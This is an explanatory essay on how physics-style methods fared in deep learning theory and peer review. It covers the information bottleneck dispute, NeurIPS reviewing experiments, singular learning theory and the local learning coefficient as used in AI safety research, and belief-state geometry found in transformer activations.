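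To explain the difference, they solved a model with one hidden neuron, whose output is tanh(wx) for a standard Gaussian input x and a weight w. With 30 bins, the measured information is about 4.9 bits when w is 1, 2.0 bits when w is 10, and 1.15 bits when w is 100. As the weight grows, more outputs land in the two end bins, until the measurement records little more than the sign of x. But the neuron itself loses no information, because tanh(wx) still determines x exactly. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero and the others spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

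Saxe's group then trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step, so the updates have no randomness. The tanh networks still compressed and the ReLU networks still did not, so random batches could not be the main cause of compression. The group also found a gap in the diffusion argument, which describes how the weights vary across training runs. The compression claim concerns how uncertain the input remains given the activity of a single trained network, and maximizing the first kind of uncertainty does not generally maximize the second.

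To test whether compression is linked to generalization, the researchers used the teacher-student model, citing Tishby's own 1992 paper with Seung and Sompolinsky. Linear students showed no compression, whether they generalized well or overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data overfitted but still compressed. A network that has to ignore part of its input does discard information about that part. But in a test with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, a linear network did this while it was still fitting the useful inputs, and its total information about the input did not fall.

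### The argument on OpenReview

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response during the 2017 review titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe's group "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group repeated its measurements with two estimators that do not use bins and still did not find the two phases. One estimator assumes a small bell curve around each observed response, and the other uses distances between neighboring responses.

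ICLR accepted *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* as a poster. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, still lists the paper it criticized, on the two phases, as unpublished. That paper spread without peer review, as a preprint and through press coverage, and quickly reached the AI safety literature. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the two phases in its main text and warns about the measurement in a footnote.

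Saxe and Advani had themselves analyzed linear networks with physicists' methods, and their solvable three-neuron network is the kind of toy model that physicists like, so the disagreement was not a case of machine learning researchers rejecting physics. The reviewers had to judge between two groups with similar tools, and neither group had yet settled what the bins measured.

### What the bins measured

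*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018), presented at ICML in 2019, resolved most of this. The tanh function never gives two different inputs the same output, so for almost any choice of weights, a tanh layer computed with perfect precision responds differently to each of the 4,096 inputs. Its true mutual information with the input therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite, and it cannot fall in either case. When Goldfeld's group repeated the original measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

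The binned measurements nevertheless reflected a real effect. During training, a layer's responses to inputs of the same class move closer together, so they tend to fall into the same bin. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed this clustering and called it a loss of information.

Goldfeld and colleagues gave mutual information a meaningful value by studying networks that add a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. A small amount hardly affects performance. On handwritten digits, a network made 51 errors on average with modest noise and 50 without it, while a much noisier one made about 2,200. They proved that their estimate converges to the true mutual information. For an error of about 10% on one of their plots, the theorem required 4 billion samples, which was more than they could feasibly use. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result, so even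 the most rigorous work in this dispute relied partly on a numerical check.

The noisy tanh network did compress. It stopped compressing when the researchers kept its weight matrices nearly orthonormal, which prevents most neurons from reaching the flat ends of the tanh curve. Without compression, its test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. The network that compressed began to overfit after about 3,200 passes through the data, while two of its layers were still compressing. These results are consistent with the claim by Saxe's group that compression is not necessary for generalization.

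But Goldfeld's group also found counterexamples to the critics' explanation. A two-neuron network with leaky ReLU, which has no flat part because it slopes slightly for negative inputs, compressed because its responses formed clusters. A noisy version of the original network with its nonlinearity removed also compressed. Tishby had therefore been right that the measurement was the weak point, but his own had the same weakness. When a physics journal reprinted the ICLR paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) revised the abstract to stress the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information.

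Chelombiev and colleagues, in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), placed the bins according to how the outputs were distributed, so the same procedure worked for any activation function. They found that fixed bins consistently underestimated compression in a ReLU network. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose neurons could take only a few values. These values served as the bins, so they could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The table lists the main results for hidden layers trained on the original task.

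| Hidden layers | Measurement | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 30 fixed bins | Yes |
| ReLU | 100 fixed bins | No |
| tanh with a little noise | Estimator with a proven error bound | Yes |
| tanh with a little noise, nearly orthonormal weights | Same estimator | No |
| tanh at low precision | Exact | Only in the last hidden layer |
| ReLU at low precision | Exact | No |

Lorenzen's group also saw compression in the output layer in every experiment. Of the 21 empirical studies they listed, six had found a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that had not was a study of infinitely wide networks by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alexander Alemi. A general law of deep learning should not depend this much on the activation function and the precision of the arithmetic.

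Some researchers still defend information bottleneck theory. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (Cao, Khan and colleagues, 2023) introduces an auxiliary function to explain why linear networks show no compression phase. As Saxe's group acknowledged, the bottleneck principle may also be useful as a training method, because an engineer can add noise to a network and reward compression directly.

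### How often two committees disagree

A single rejection is poor evidence that reviewers dislike physics, as two experiments at NeurIPS show. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

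The committees disagreed about fewer papers than the roughly 64 expected if they had accepted the same numbers at random. Years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations and found that, among accepted papers, higher scores did not predict more citations.

Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown to more than 9,000 submissions. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and new committees would again have changed about half of the accepted list. A paper with an even chance of acceptance at each submission would be rejected twice in a row a quarter of the time.

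These experiments do not show that physics-style papers get fair treatment, because committees can be both inconsistent and biased, and neither experiment reported results for such papers separately. A study would also need a lot of data to detect a modest bias. If 25% of papers were usually accepted but only 20% of physics-style papers of equal quality were, it would need about 1,100 papers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hardest part would be judging whether the papers were of equal quality without using the reviewers' scores.

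In the year of the bottleneck dispute, ICLR accepted papers in both styles, including the one by Lee, Bahri and colleagues that took layer widths to infinity one at a time and the more careful treatment by Matthews and colleagues. Edalat's reviews suggest that reviewers may not know a paper's subject, which is a milder problem than hostility. A non-expert cannot easily tell a harmless approximation from a serious one, and may reasonably give a cautious score.

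### How authors adapted

Some physicists now prove part of what they calculate. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, presented at NeurIPS in 2018 by Marylou Gabrié, Andre Manoel and colleagues, addressed mutual information, the quantity at the center of the bottleneck dispute. They used the replica method to derive a heuristic formula for it in networks with several layers, assuming that the weight matrices have no preferred directions. They also proved the formula for the special case of two layers with Gaussian random weights.

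Training normally destroys the randomness that their formula requires, so they wrote each weight matrix as the product of two fixed random rotations and a set of stretching factors, and trained only those factors. This let them track the mutual information during learning, and they found no clear relationship between compression and generalization. A reviewer who distrusted the replica method could rely on the proof for the simplest case and on the experiments for the others. The drawback was the restriction on the weights, since engineers do not train networks this way.

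Authors can also publish the same work for two audiences. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics*, a physics journal, reprints selected machine learning conference papers, including those by Saxe's and Gabrié's groups. The journal version of Saxe's paper is 34 pages long, so the group did not face Edalat's choice between proofs and explanation. A reprint also gives physicists a journal article to show physics colleagues who may not know how selective NeurIPS or ICLR is.

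Workshops offer a less formal route. Lee and Bahri helped organize one on theoretical physics for deep learning at ICML in 2019, and NeurIPS has a long-running workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences. Authors can usually present unfinished work there and submit it elsewhere later. Workshop reviewers are more likely to know the methods, but a workshop paper counts for less in hiring, and the learning theorists who would object to it may never read it.

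Other authors have tried to educate their future reviewers. The replica tutorial by Bordelon and colleagues grew out of a seminar on machine learning theory that Barak taught, with Bordelon and Shan among the students. It starts with optimization, which computer scientists already know, and introduces the physics from there.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which opened in 2022, asks reviewers whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It does not require a new method or a better benchmark score for acceptance, and authors can submit at any time of year. A physicist could publish a heuristic derivation there by describing it as a calculation that agrees with simulations, much as Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label conjectures. Reviewers may still disagree about whether agreement with simulations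 is convincing evidence.

### The NeurIPS 2025 awards

In 2025 NeurIPS honored seven papers, four as best papers and three as runners-up, and two of the seven used physicists' methods. This is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against such work, though awards are weak evidence of how an average paper fares. Award committees may also consult specialists more thoroughly than ordinary reviewing does. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues report in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that each member of their committee asked several experts about the papers under consideration, and they call the selection inherently subjective.

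One of the best papers was *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, by Tony Bonnaire, Raphaël Urfin, Giulio Biroli and Marc Mézard. Mézard had rederived Gardner's result with the cavity method 36 years earlier. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. A model that fitted its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so the ability of diffusion models to make new ones needs an explanation.

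The four researchers found two important times in training. After the first, the model makes good new images, and after the second, it begins to copy the training set. The first does not depend on the number of training images, while the second grows in proportion to that number. With ten times as many images, an engineer has about ten times as long to stop training before copying starts. The researchers measured this in a standard image network trained on photographs of faces.

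They then calculated the two times in a simplified model built on fixed random functions, the same type that Belkin's group had used to show double descent. Under gradient descent, the error in each direction of weight space shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ measures how strongly the data constrain that direction, so a direction takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. When the model has many more weights than examples, the values of λ separate into two groups. The larger values correspond to features of the whole population of images and hardly change with n. The smaller ones correspond to peculiarities of individual training images and shrink as 1/n, so the time to learn them grows as n.

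The calculation does not prove anything about the full image network, whose features change during training. The case for the paper rests on the agreement between the calculation and the network, and on a prediction that any laboratory can test by varying n.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and the physicist Jeff Gore, was a runner-up. It examines why the error of language models falls as a power of their size. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The idea is important in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a trained network that produce its behavior. The researchers took a small model that Anthropic had built to study superposition and adjusted weight decay to control how many features shared its dimensions.

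With little superposition, a model of width m represents only the m most common features and ignores the others. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−a), with a above 1, the total frequency of the ignored features falls as m^(−(a−1)). The error then follows a power law only because the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the model represents nearly all the features, and its errors come from interference between their directions. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so the error falls roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions.

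Liu, Liu and Gore checked this against several families of openly available language models. The models' features overlapped strongly, and the part of the error that depends on width fell with an exponent of about 0.9, close to the predicted 1. This argument is also heuristic. Other mechanisms could produce an exponent near 1, and real features are not independent as in the small model. The overlap check makes the explanation more credible than the exponent alone would, because it tests the proposed cause as well as its result.

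## 2022 to 2026: Singular learning theory in AI safety

Sumio Watanabe proved the main theorems of singular learning theory years before anyone in AI safety took an interest in it. The dispute is about whether those theorems apply to the networks people train, whereas most of the physics-style work that reviewers questioned had unproved steps in its central calculation.

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models, such as deep networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a hidden neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. In 2022 Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and colleagues published "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" in a journal. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and others then brought the theory to AI safety researchers, largely through meetings and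 forum posts such as *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*. Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, has based much of its work on the theory.

### Watanabe's formula

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights and calculates how probable the observed data are, averaged over that distribution. The free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of this average. The name comes from physics, and statisticians call the same quantity the negative log marginal likelihood. Watanabe proved that for a large number of examples n,

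F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the lowest average loss the model can reach, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The formula omits a term that stays bounded as n grows. If two models fit equally well, the data favor the one with the lower free energy.

In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to penalize extra parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2.

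The smallest interesting case is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, when the right answer is always zero. Its loss is proportional to a²b², so the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. These solutions form a cross whose center is a singularity. An ordinary model with loss a² + b² has zero loss only when both weights are zero. The table compares the two models for a million examples, with both weights uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

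| | Loss a² + b² | Loss a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| λ log n | 13.82 | 6.91 |
| (m − 1) log log n | 0 | 2.63 |
| Free energy from the formula | 13.82 | 4.28 |
| Free energy calculated directly | 14.06 | 4.96 |

Both models have two weights and can fit the data perfectly, but the data favor the singular one by a factor of about 8,900. The formula predicts about 14,000 because it leaves out the bounded term.

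The values of λ and m come from the volume of nearly perfect solutions. For the ordinary model, the share of weight settings with loss below a small tolerance ε is πε/4. For the singular model it is

√ε × [1 + ½ log(1/ε)]

When ε is one millionth, these shares are about 0.00008% and 0.8%. The exponent of ε is λ, and the extra logarithm makes m equal to 2. Watanabe used a theorem in algebraic geometry by Heisuke Hironaka to prove that the volume follows a law of this form under very general conditions.

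If m is 1, halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify the weights. The learning coefficient also determines the average excess error of Bayesian learning, which is about λ/n if the model can represent the truth, compared with d/(2n) for an ordinary model. This suggests 2λ as one possible answer to Breiman's question about the effective number of parameters.

### Sampling around a trained network

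Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of model, and one number for a whole model cannot distinguish between its solutions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a version of λ for the region around a single solution w* and proposed a way to estimate it for large networks.

The researcher starts at w* and takes many small steps through the space of weights. Each step combines a gradient from a random batch of data, a pull back toward w* and some random noise. This procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is meant to visit low-loss settings more often than high-loss ones. The estimate is

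λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

where β = 1/log n. A large β keeps the walk close to the lowest loss, so physicists would call it an inverse temperature.

Physicists would also recognize why the estimate works. At a fixed temperature, each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds the same amount to the average loss, however steep the rise. That amount is ½ after multiplying by nβ. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. An ordinary model with d parameters therefore gives d/2, as it should. Unlike most earlier measures of "flatness", the local learning coefficient does not measure how sharply the loss curves.

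Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks with only linear layers, for which Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The team then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR10. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave higher test accuracy and a lower estimate, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. Because nobody knows the true coefficient of an image network, the team compared estimates only between networks that differed in a single setting.

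The a²b² example shows why the comparison is more reliable than the estimate itself. Even without the pull toward w*, the estimate from a million examples would be 0.42 instead of 0.5, because the multiplicity still affects it. The pull also lowers estimates. In a direction where it is as strong as the loss, a squared term contributes ¼ instead of ½.

### Stages of training

Timaeus researchers hope to use the coefficient to see when a network's internal structure changes. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a forum post introducing the estimator, suggests uses in interpretability and in detecting when a model is working abnormally, and predicts that the method will become a standard part of alignment research. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* compares training to the growth of an embryo, whose stem cells differentiate in several distinct steps before reaching their final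 type. If a dangerous ability formed in a similar stage, a researcher might notice the change without knowing in advance what to test for. Murfet discussed these hopes, and whether the theory could also speed up AI capabilities, on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, 2024).

In the main test so far, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads, the parts that let a transformer use earlier words. The other was given pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next answer. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer it from the examples in that sequence, an ability called in-context learning.

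They estimated the coefficient at many points during training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimates leveled off. They then looked for changes in the networks' behavior and structure.

| Training steps | Estimated coefficient | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | | |
| 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Starts using word order and learns common phrases |
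| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Some first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Second-layer heads learn to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | Noisy | No firm conclusion |
| **Linear-rule model** | | |
| 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns to answer zero whatever the examples |
| 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
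| 126,000–320,000 | Falls | Same decline, and more weights shrink to zero |
| After 320,000 | Little change | No significant change found |

By the fourth stage, when a name such as "Dursley" appeared for the second time in a text, the language model predicted the later fragments of the name much better than before. This depends on an induction circuit, in which one head records which token came before each position and another uses that record to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Anthropic researchers had described such circuits in 2022. Hoogland's group found that the heads involved began to connect during the second stage, before the circuit had any measurable effect on the output.

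Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and found the first four language stages and all five linear-rule stages every time. Standard measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries in the linear-rule model. The estimates were practical for models of this size and took about 200 hours on a single graphics processor for the whole language run.

This is good evidence that the estimate responds to something real about training, but weaker evidence about what that is. The position of a boundary depends on how much the researcher smooths the curve and whether time is on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who tracks many features of a network is also likely to find some that change near a given boundary. Hoogland and colleagues call the link between the coefficient and development suggestive and say that a causal connection remains to be established. They also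 could not fully explain the stages in which the coefficient fell. In the linear-rule model, they suspect that weights shrinking to zero caused the fall, because a network that has stopped using a weight is less sensitive to changes elsewhere.

A follow-up presented at ICLR in 2025, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the measure to individual heads of a two-layer language model. It showed heads taking on different roles during training and led to the discovery of a previously unknown circuit. Measuring individual heads is closer to what safety researchers want, since they cannot tell from a single number for a whole network which part has changed.

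### Where the proofs stop

Watanabe's theorems are rigorous. They assume Bayesian learning, independent examples, an analytic loss function (a particular kind of smooth function) and a limit on the loss's random variation. They describe what happens as the number of examples grows while the network stays the same size.

Each step from there to the transformer experiments is heuristic. Lau and colleagues replaced a small ball around the solution with a penalty for moving away from it. They sampled with random batches because full gradients require too much computation, and they used the same data to find the solution and to measure the loss around it. Their tests suggest that these changes do little harm in linear networks, but those networks are much simpler than transformers.

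Hoogland and colleagues went further by estimating the coefficient throughout training. Its definition requires a local minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. The walk could then move downhill and produce a negative estimate. A strong enough pull prevents this, and the estimates were stable, but the researchers call the reason an open problem. They also used a much higher temperature than the theory prescribes. For a million examples, nβ should be about 72,000, but they set it to 21.7 for the language model. At that setting, the estimate for the a²b² example would be 0.30 instead of 0.5.

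Mathematicians could settle doubts about replica calculations by proving or refuting the answers. But another theorem about Bayesian learning would not settle the doubts about these experiments, just as proofs about spin glasses could not show that deep networks resemble spin glasses.

### Skalse's objection about generalization

In November 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse published the best-known criticism, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data, although some introductions to it suggested that it did. He called its result on generalization "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model.

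Skalse's example was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to the fourth degree. The theory applies to this model, but he arranged the parameters so that a less plausible guess has a lower learning coefficient than a more plausible one. A low coefficient therefore does not guarantee that a function is simple in the everyday sense.

Murfet replied in the comments that the coefficient instead measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights, which depends on how the model represents functions. He then separated two questions about generalization. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. But he agreed that existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about, since hardly any of those results are specific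 to neural networks.

He also accepted the complaint about the introductions. He had met people who believed the theory had solved the second question, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair. He thought the theory was valuable mainly for understanding sudden changes in training and the structures that emerge from them. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for that. Liam Carroll, who had written one of the introductions, defended its title, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", as a way to get attention for a theory almost nobody knew. He thought the polynomial example was unrepresentative and that low coefficients usually do go with simple functions in real networks. Skalse believed this too, but pointed out that it was an additional assumption, not part of the theory.

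Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides would have prevented much of the argument. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on nearly every technical point. The discussion narrowed the case for the theory in AI safety from explaining generalization to monitoring training, which makes the transformer experiments more important.

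### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights, while Bayesian learning assigns probability to all of them in proportion to how well they explain the data. Gradient descent can therefore miss a region with a huge volume of good solutions. Murfet listed this difference among the unresolved points in his reply to Skalse. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, commented in the same discussion that it is much more important than many people realize. He wrote that without this difference, nobody could explain why a network that can learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) sometimes just memorizes the answers.

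Another mismatch is that the preferred solution in Watanabe's formula can switch suddenly as the number of examples grows, whereas during training that number is fixed and only the number of steps grows.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems by limiting what they use the theory to explain. They study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. They use the learning coefficient to decide which of two solutions a Bayesian would prefer, and leave the timing of the switch to be explained by the dynamics of training. In their experiments on modular addition, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalization. They note that gradient descent with noisy steps can often be approximated by the kind of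 random walk the estimator uses, which is the usual defense of applying Bayesian results to trained networks. The approximation holds only under certain conditions, so it makes the application more plausible but does not prove it valid.

The same group derived exact coefficients for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For addition modulo a prime p with K hidden neurons, a typical solution has

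λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as K is not too large. With p = 97 and K = 100, this is 14,500. An ordinary model with the same 29,100 weights would have a coefficient of 14,550, so a typical solution is hardly singular at all. Cullen and colleagues point out that special solutions, such as those in which several neurons do the same job, can have much lower values. The practical importance of the theory depends on how often training finds solutions like these.

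### Vaintrob's objection about finite data

Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky applied the estimator to modular addition at a hackathon in October 2023, an early outside use that they described in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. Vaintrob also criticizes the theory behind the estimator, arguing that real networks never have enough data for Watanabe's formula to dominate the terms it neglects.

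*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh neurons, no biases and 256 weights that has to learn the zero function. If the 128 output weights are all zero, the 128 input weights can take any value. Only the output weights matter at such a solution, so the predicted coefficient is half of 128, or 64.

To find out when this value appears, Vaintrob splits the network's output into a series of wave-like components whose sizes fall off very quickly. With n examples, any component that contributes much less than 1/n to the loss has no effect, so the network behaves as if it had far fewer than 128 relevant directions. The estimate should then grow roughly as the square of log n and reach 64 only when n is astronomically large. Vaintrob can prove that the estimate stays low, but his derivation of the exact growth is heuristic. The predicted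 growth agreed with a sampling experiment, though he admits that sampling at low temperatures is difficult and that the experiment could be flawed.

He also argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that exact singularities are fragile. Adding any positive multiple of a² + b² to the loss a²b², however small, raises the learning coefficient from ½ to 1. Trained networks only approximate their targets, so the true coefficient of a realistic network may be close to that of an ordinary model.

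As an example, Vaintrob considers splitting a network's weight matrix into two smaller factors. Watanabe's formula applies cleanly if the matrix has some strong components and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, the strengths decline roughly as a power law, with no gap between large and negligible ones. He reports that the singular approximation then gets even the free energy's growth rate wrong.

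The small term added to a²b² can also be used to defend the theory. If its size is one billionth, it barely changes the free energy with a million examples, so an approximate singularity can control learning at realistic scales even though it disappears in the limit. Vaintrob accepts that this may happen in small parts of a network. Supporters can also cite the accurate estimates for linear networks with 100 million parameters, but Vaintrob treats highly symmetric linear models as an exception. In 2023 Murfet had already said that the assumption of infinite data needed checking, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that lower-order terms may matter.

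This dispute casts little doubt on the experiments. Vaintrob thinks the estimator measures the effective size of the region of good solutions at a chosen resolution, whether or not that size is due to a singularity. He considers Timaeus's measurements valuable but would describe them in terms of thermodynamics. He thinks the name "learning coefficient" is wrong for nearly every network researchers apply it to.

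*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a more practical criticism, describing the walk's pull toward the solution as ad hoc and noting that the walk may need many passes through the data to settle. It proposes measuring the volume of similar networks directly from a small number of samples. Hoogland's group had published its own list of ways the walk can fail, including estimates that explode, never settle or turn negative, with instructions for spotting each. Researchers who follow these instructions still have to choose the strength of the pull and the temperature by trial and error, and these choices affect the result. Testing whether both methods find the same stages in the same network would be a useful check.

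### Two papers in review

Edmund Lau, Murfet and Wei posted the first version of the estimator paper, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, in August 2023. In February 2024, Zach Furman and Lau posted a separate preprint on larger networks, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. Furman and George Wang of Timaeus later joined Lau, Murfet and Wei to revise the 2023 paper. The revision appeared as *The Local Learning Coefficient* in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

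Wei's page for the published paper describes the earlier formulation as "emphasising the mathematics". The revised paper explains the coefficient with volumes and pictures and puts most of the theory in appendices. Edalat had offered NIPS reviewers a similar change. The revision is not evidence that reviewers objected to the mathematics, because authors also rewrite papers for their own reasons and two of the five authors were new.

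The transformer paper's title changed more often. It began in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. A shorter version on the language model, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, was one of three papers honored in the best paper awards at an ICML workshop on learning dynamics in July 2024. In February 2025 the group revised the full paper and renamed it *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. By August, TMLR had accepted the paper with "Drives" in the title replaced by "and".

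"Drives" is a causal claim, but the experiments show only that two kinds of change happen at about the same time, so the final title fits the evidence better. Reviewers may have requested the change, given TMLR's reviewing criteria, but Hoogland and colleagues could equally have made it unprompted. The published version appeared in 2025, and by November 2026 the coefficient was included among the methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety.

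## 2024 to 2026: Belief states and renormalization in AI safety

Singular learning theory gave AI safety researchers a number to measure, but it did not predict what they would find inside a particular network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), the former neuroscientist Adam Shai and a group of physicists calculated a detailed shape in advance and then looked for it in a transformer's activations. They based the calculation on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed for chaotic systems. Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers started an AI safety organization, Simplex, to continue the work.

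### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process has a state that changes at random and emits a token at each step, but an observer sees only the tokens. The simplest example in the paper repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit" and has three hidden states. S0 always emits 0 and leads to S1. S1 always emits 1 and leads to SR. SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S0.

An observer who knows these rules but starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The process may have been in S1, which always emits 1, or in SR, which does so half of the time. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1/2. Dividing by this total gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in S1 and is now in SR, and 1/3 that it was in SR and is now in S0. This distribution over the hidden states is the observer's belief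 state. In general, a token x changes the belief η to

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

where row i, column j of the table Tₓ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

| Tokens seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
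| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the one after it. An observer who remembered only the next-token forecast would predict less accurately one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to track the whole belief, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

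### A fractal inside a transformer

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state usually emits its own token and persists. If an observer starts with equal belief in each state, an A raises the belief in the first state to 85%. A second A raises it to 97%, while a B instead would leave 36% on the first state, 59% on the second and 5% on the third.

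A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle pulled toward one corner, and the next token shrinks and distorts these triangles again. The beliefs for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a shape made of smaller and smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences, without giving it any information about the hidden states. At each position the network passes 64 numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. The researchers recorded these numbers at the last layer for every possible input to the network's ten-token window, a total of 88,572 strings of one to ten tokens. They then used linear regression to fit weights W and an offset c so that Wa + c, where a is the list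 of 64 numbers, was as close as possible to the correct belief. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, far too few to produce such a detailed shape from unrelated data. The shape was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. Fitting the regression on 20% of the data and testing it on the rest hardly changed the error. When the researchers kept the same fractal but shuffled which string went with which belief, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle.

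However, results on Mess3 cannot show that the network stores more than its next-token forecast. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the other tokens follow the same rule. The forecasts therefore form the same fractal at about two-thirds the size, and any good predictor has to compute those forecasts.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. The regression failed on the last layer but succeeded when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The network had apparently kept distinctions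 that later predictions depend on and dropped them just before its output. Combining layers also gives the regression about four times as many inputs, so this fit is less impressive than a similar fit to one layer.

### Older work on beliefs

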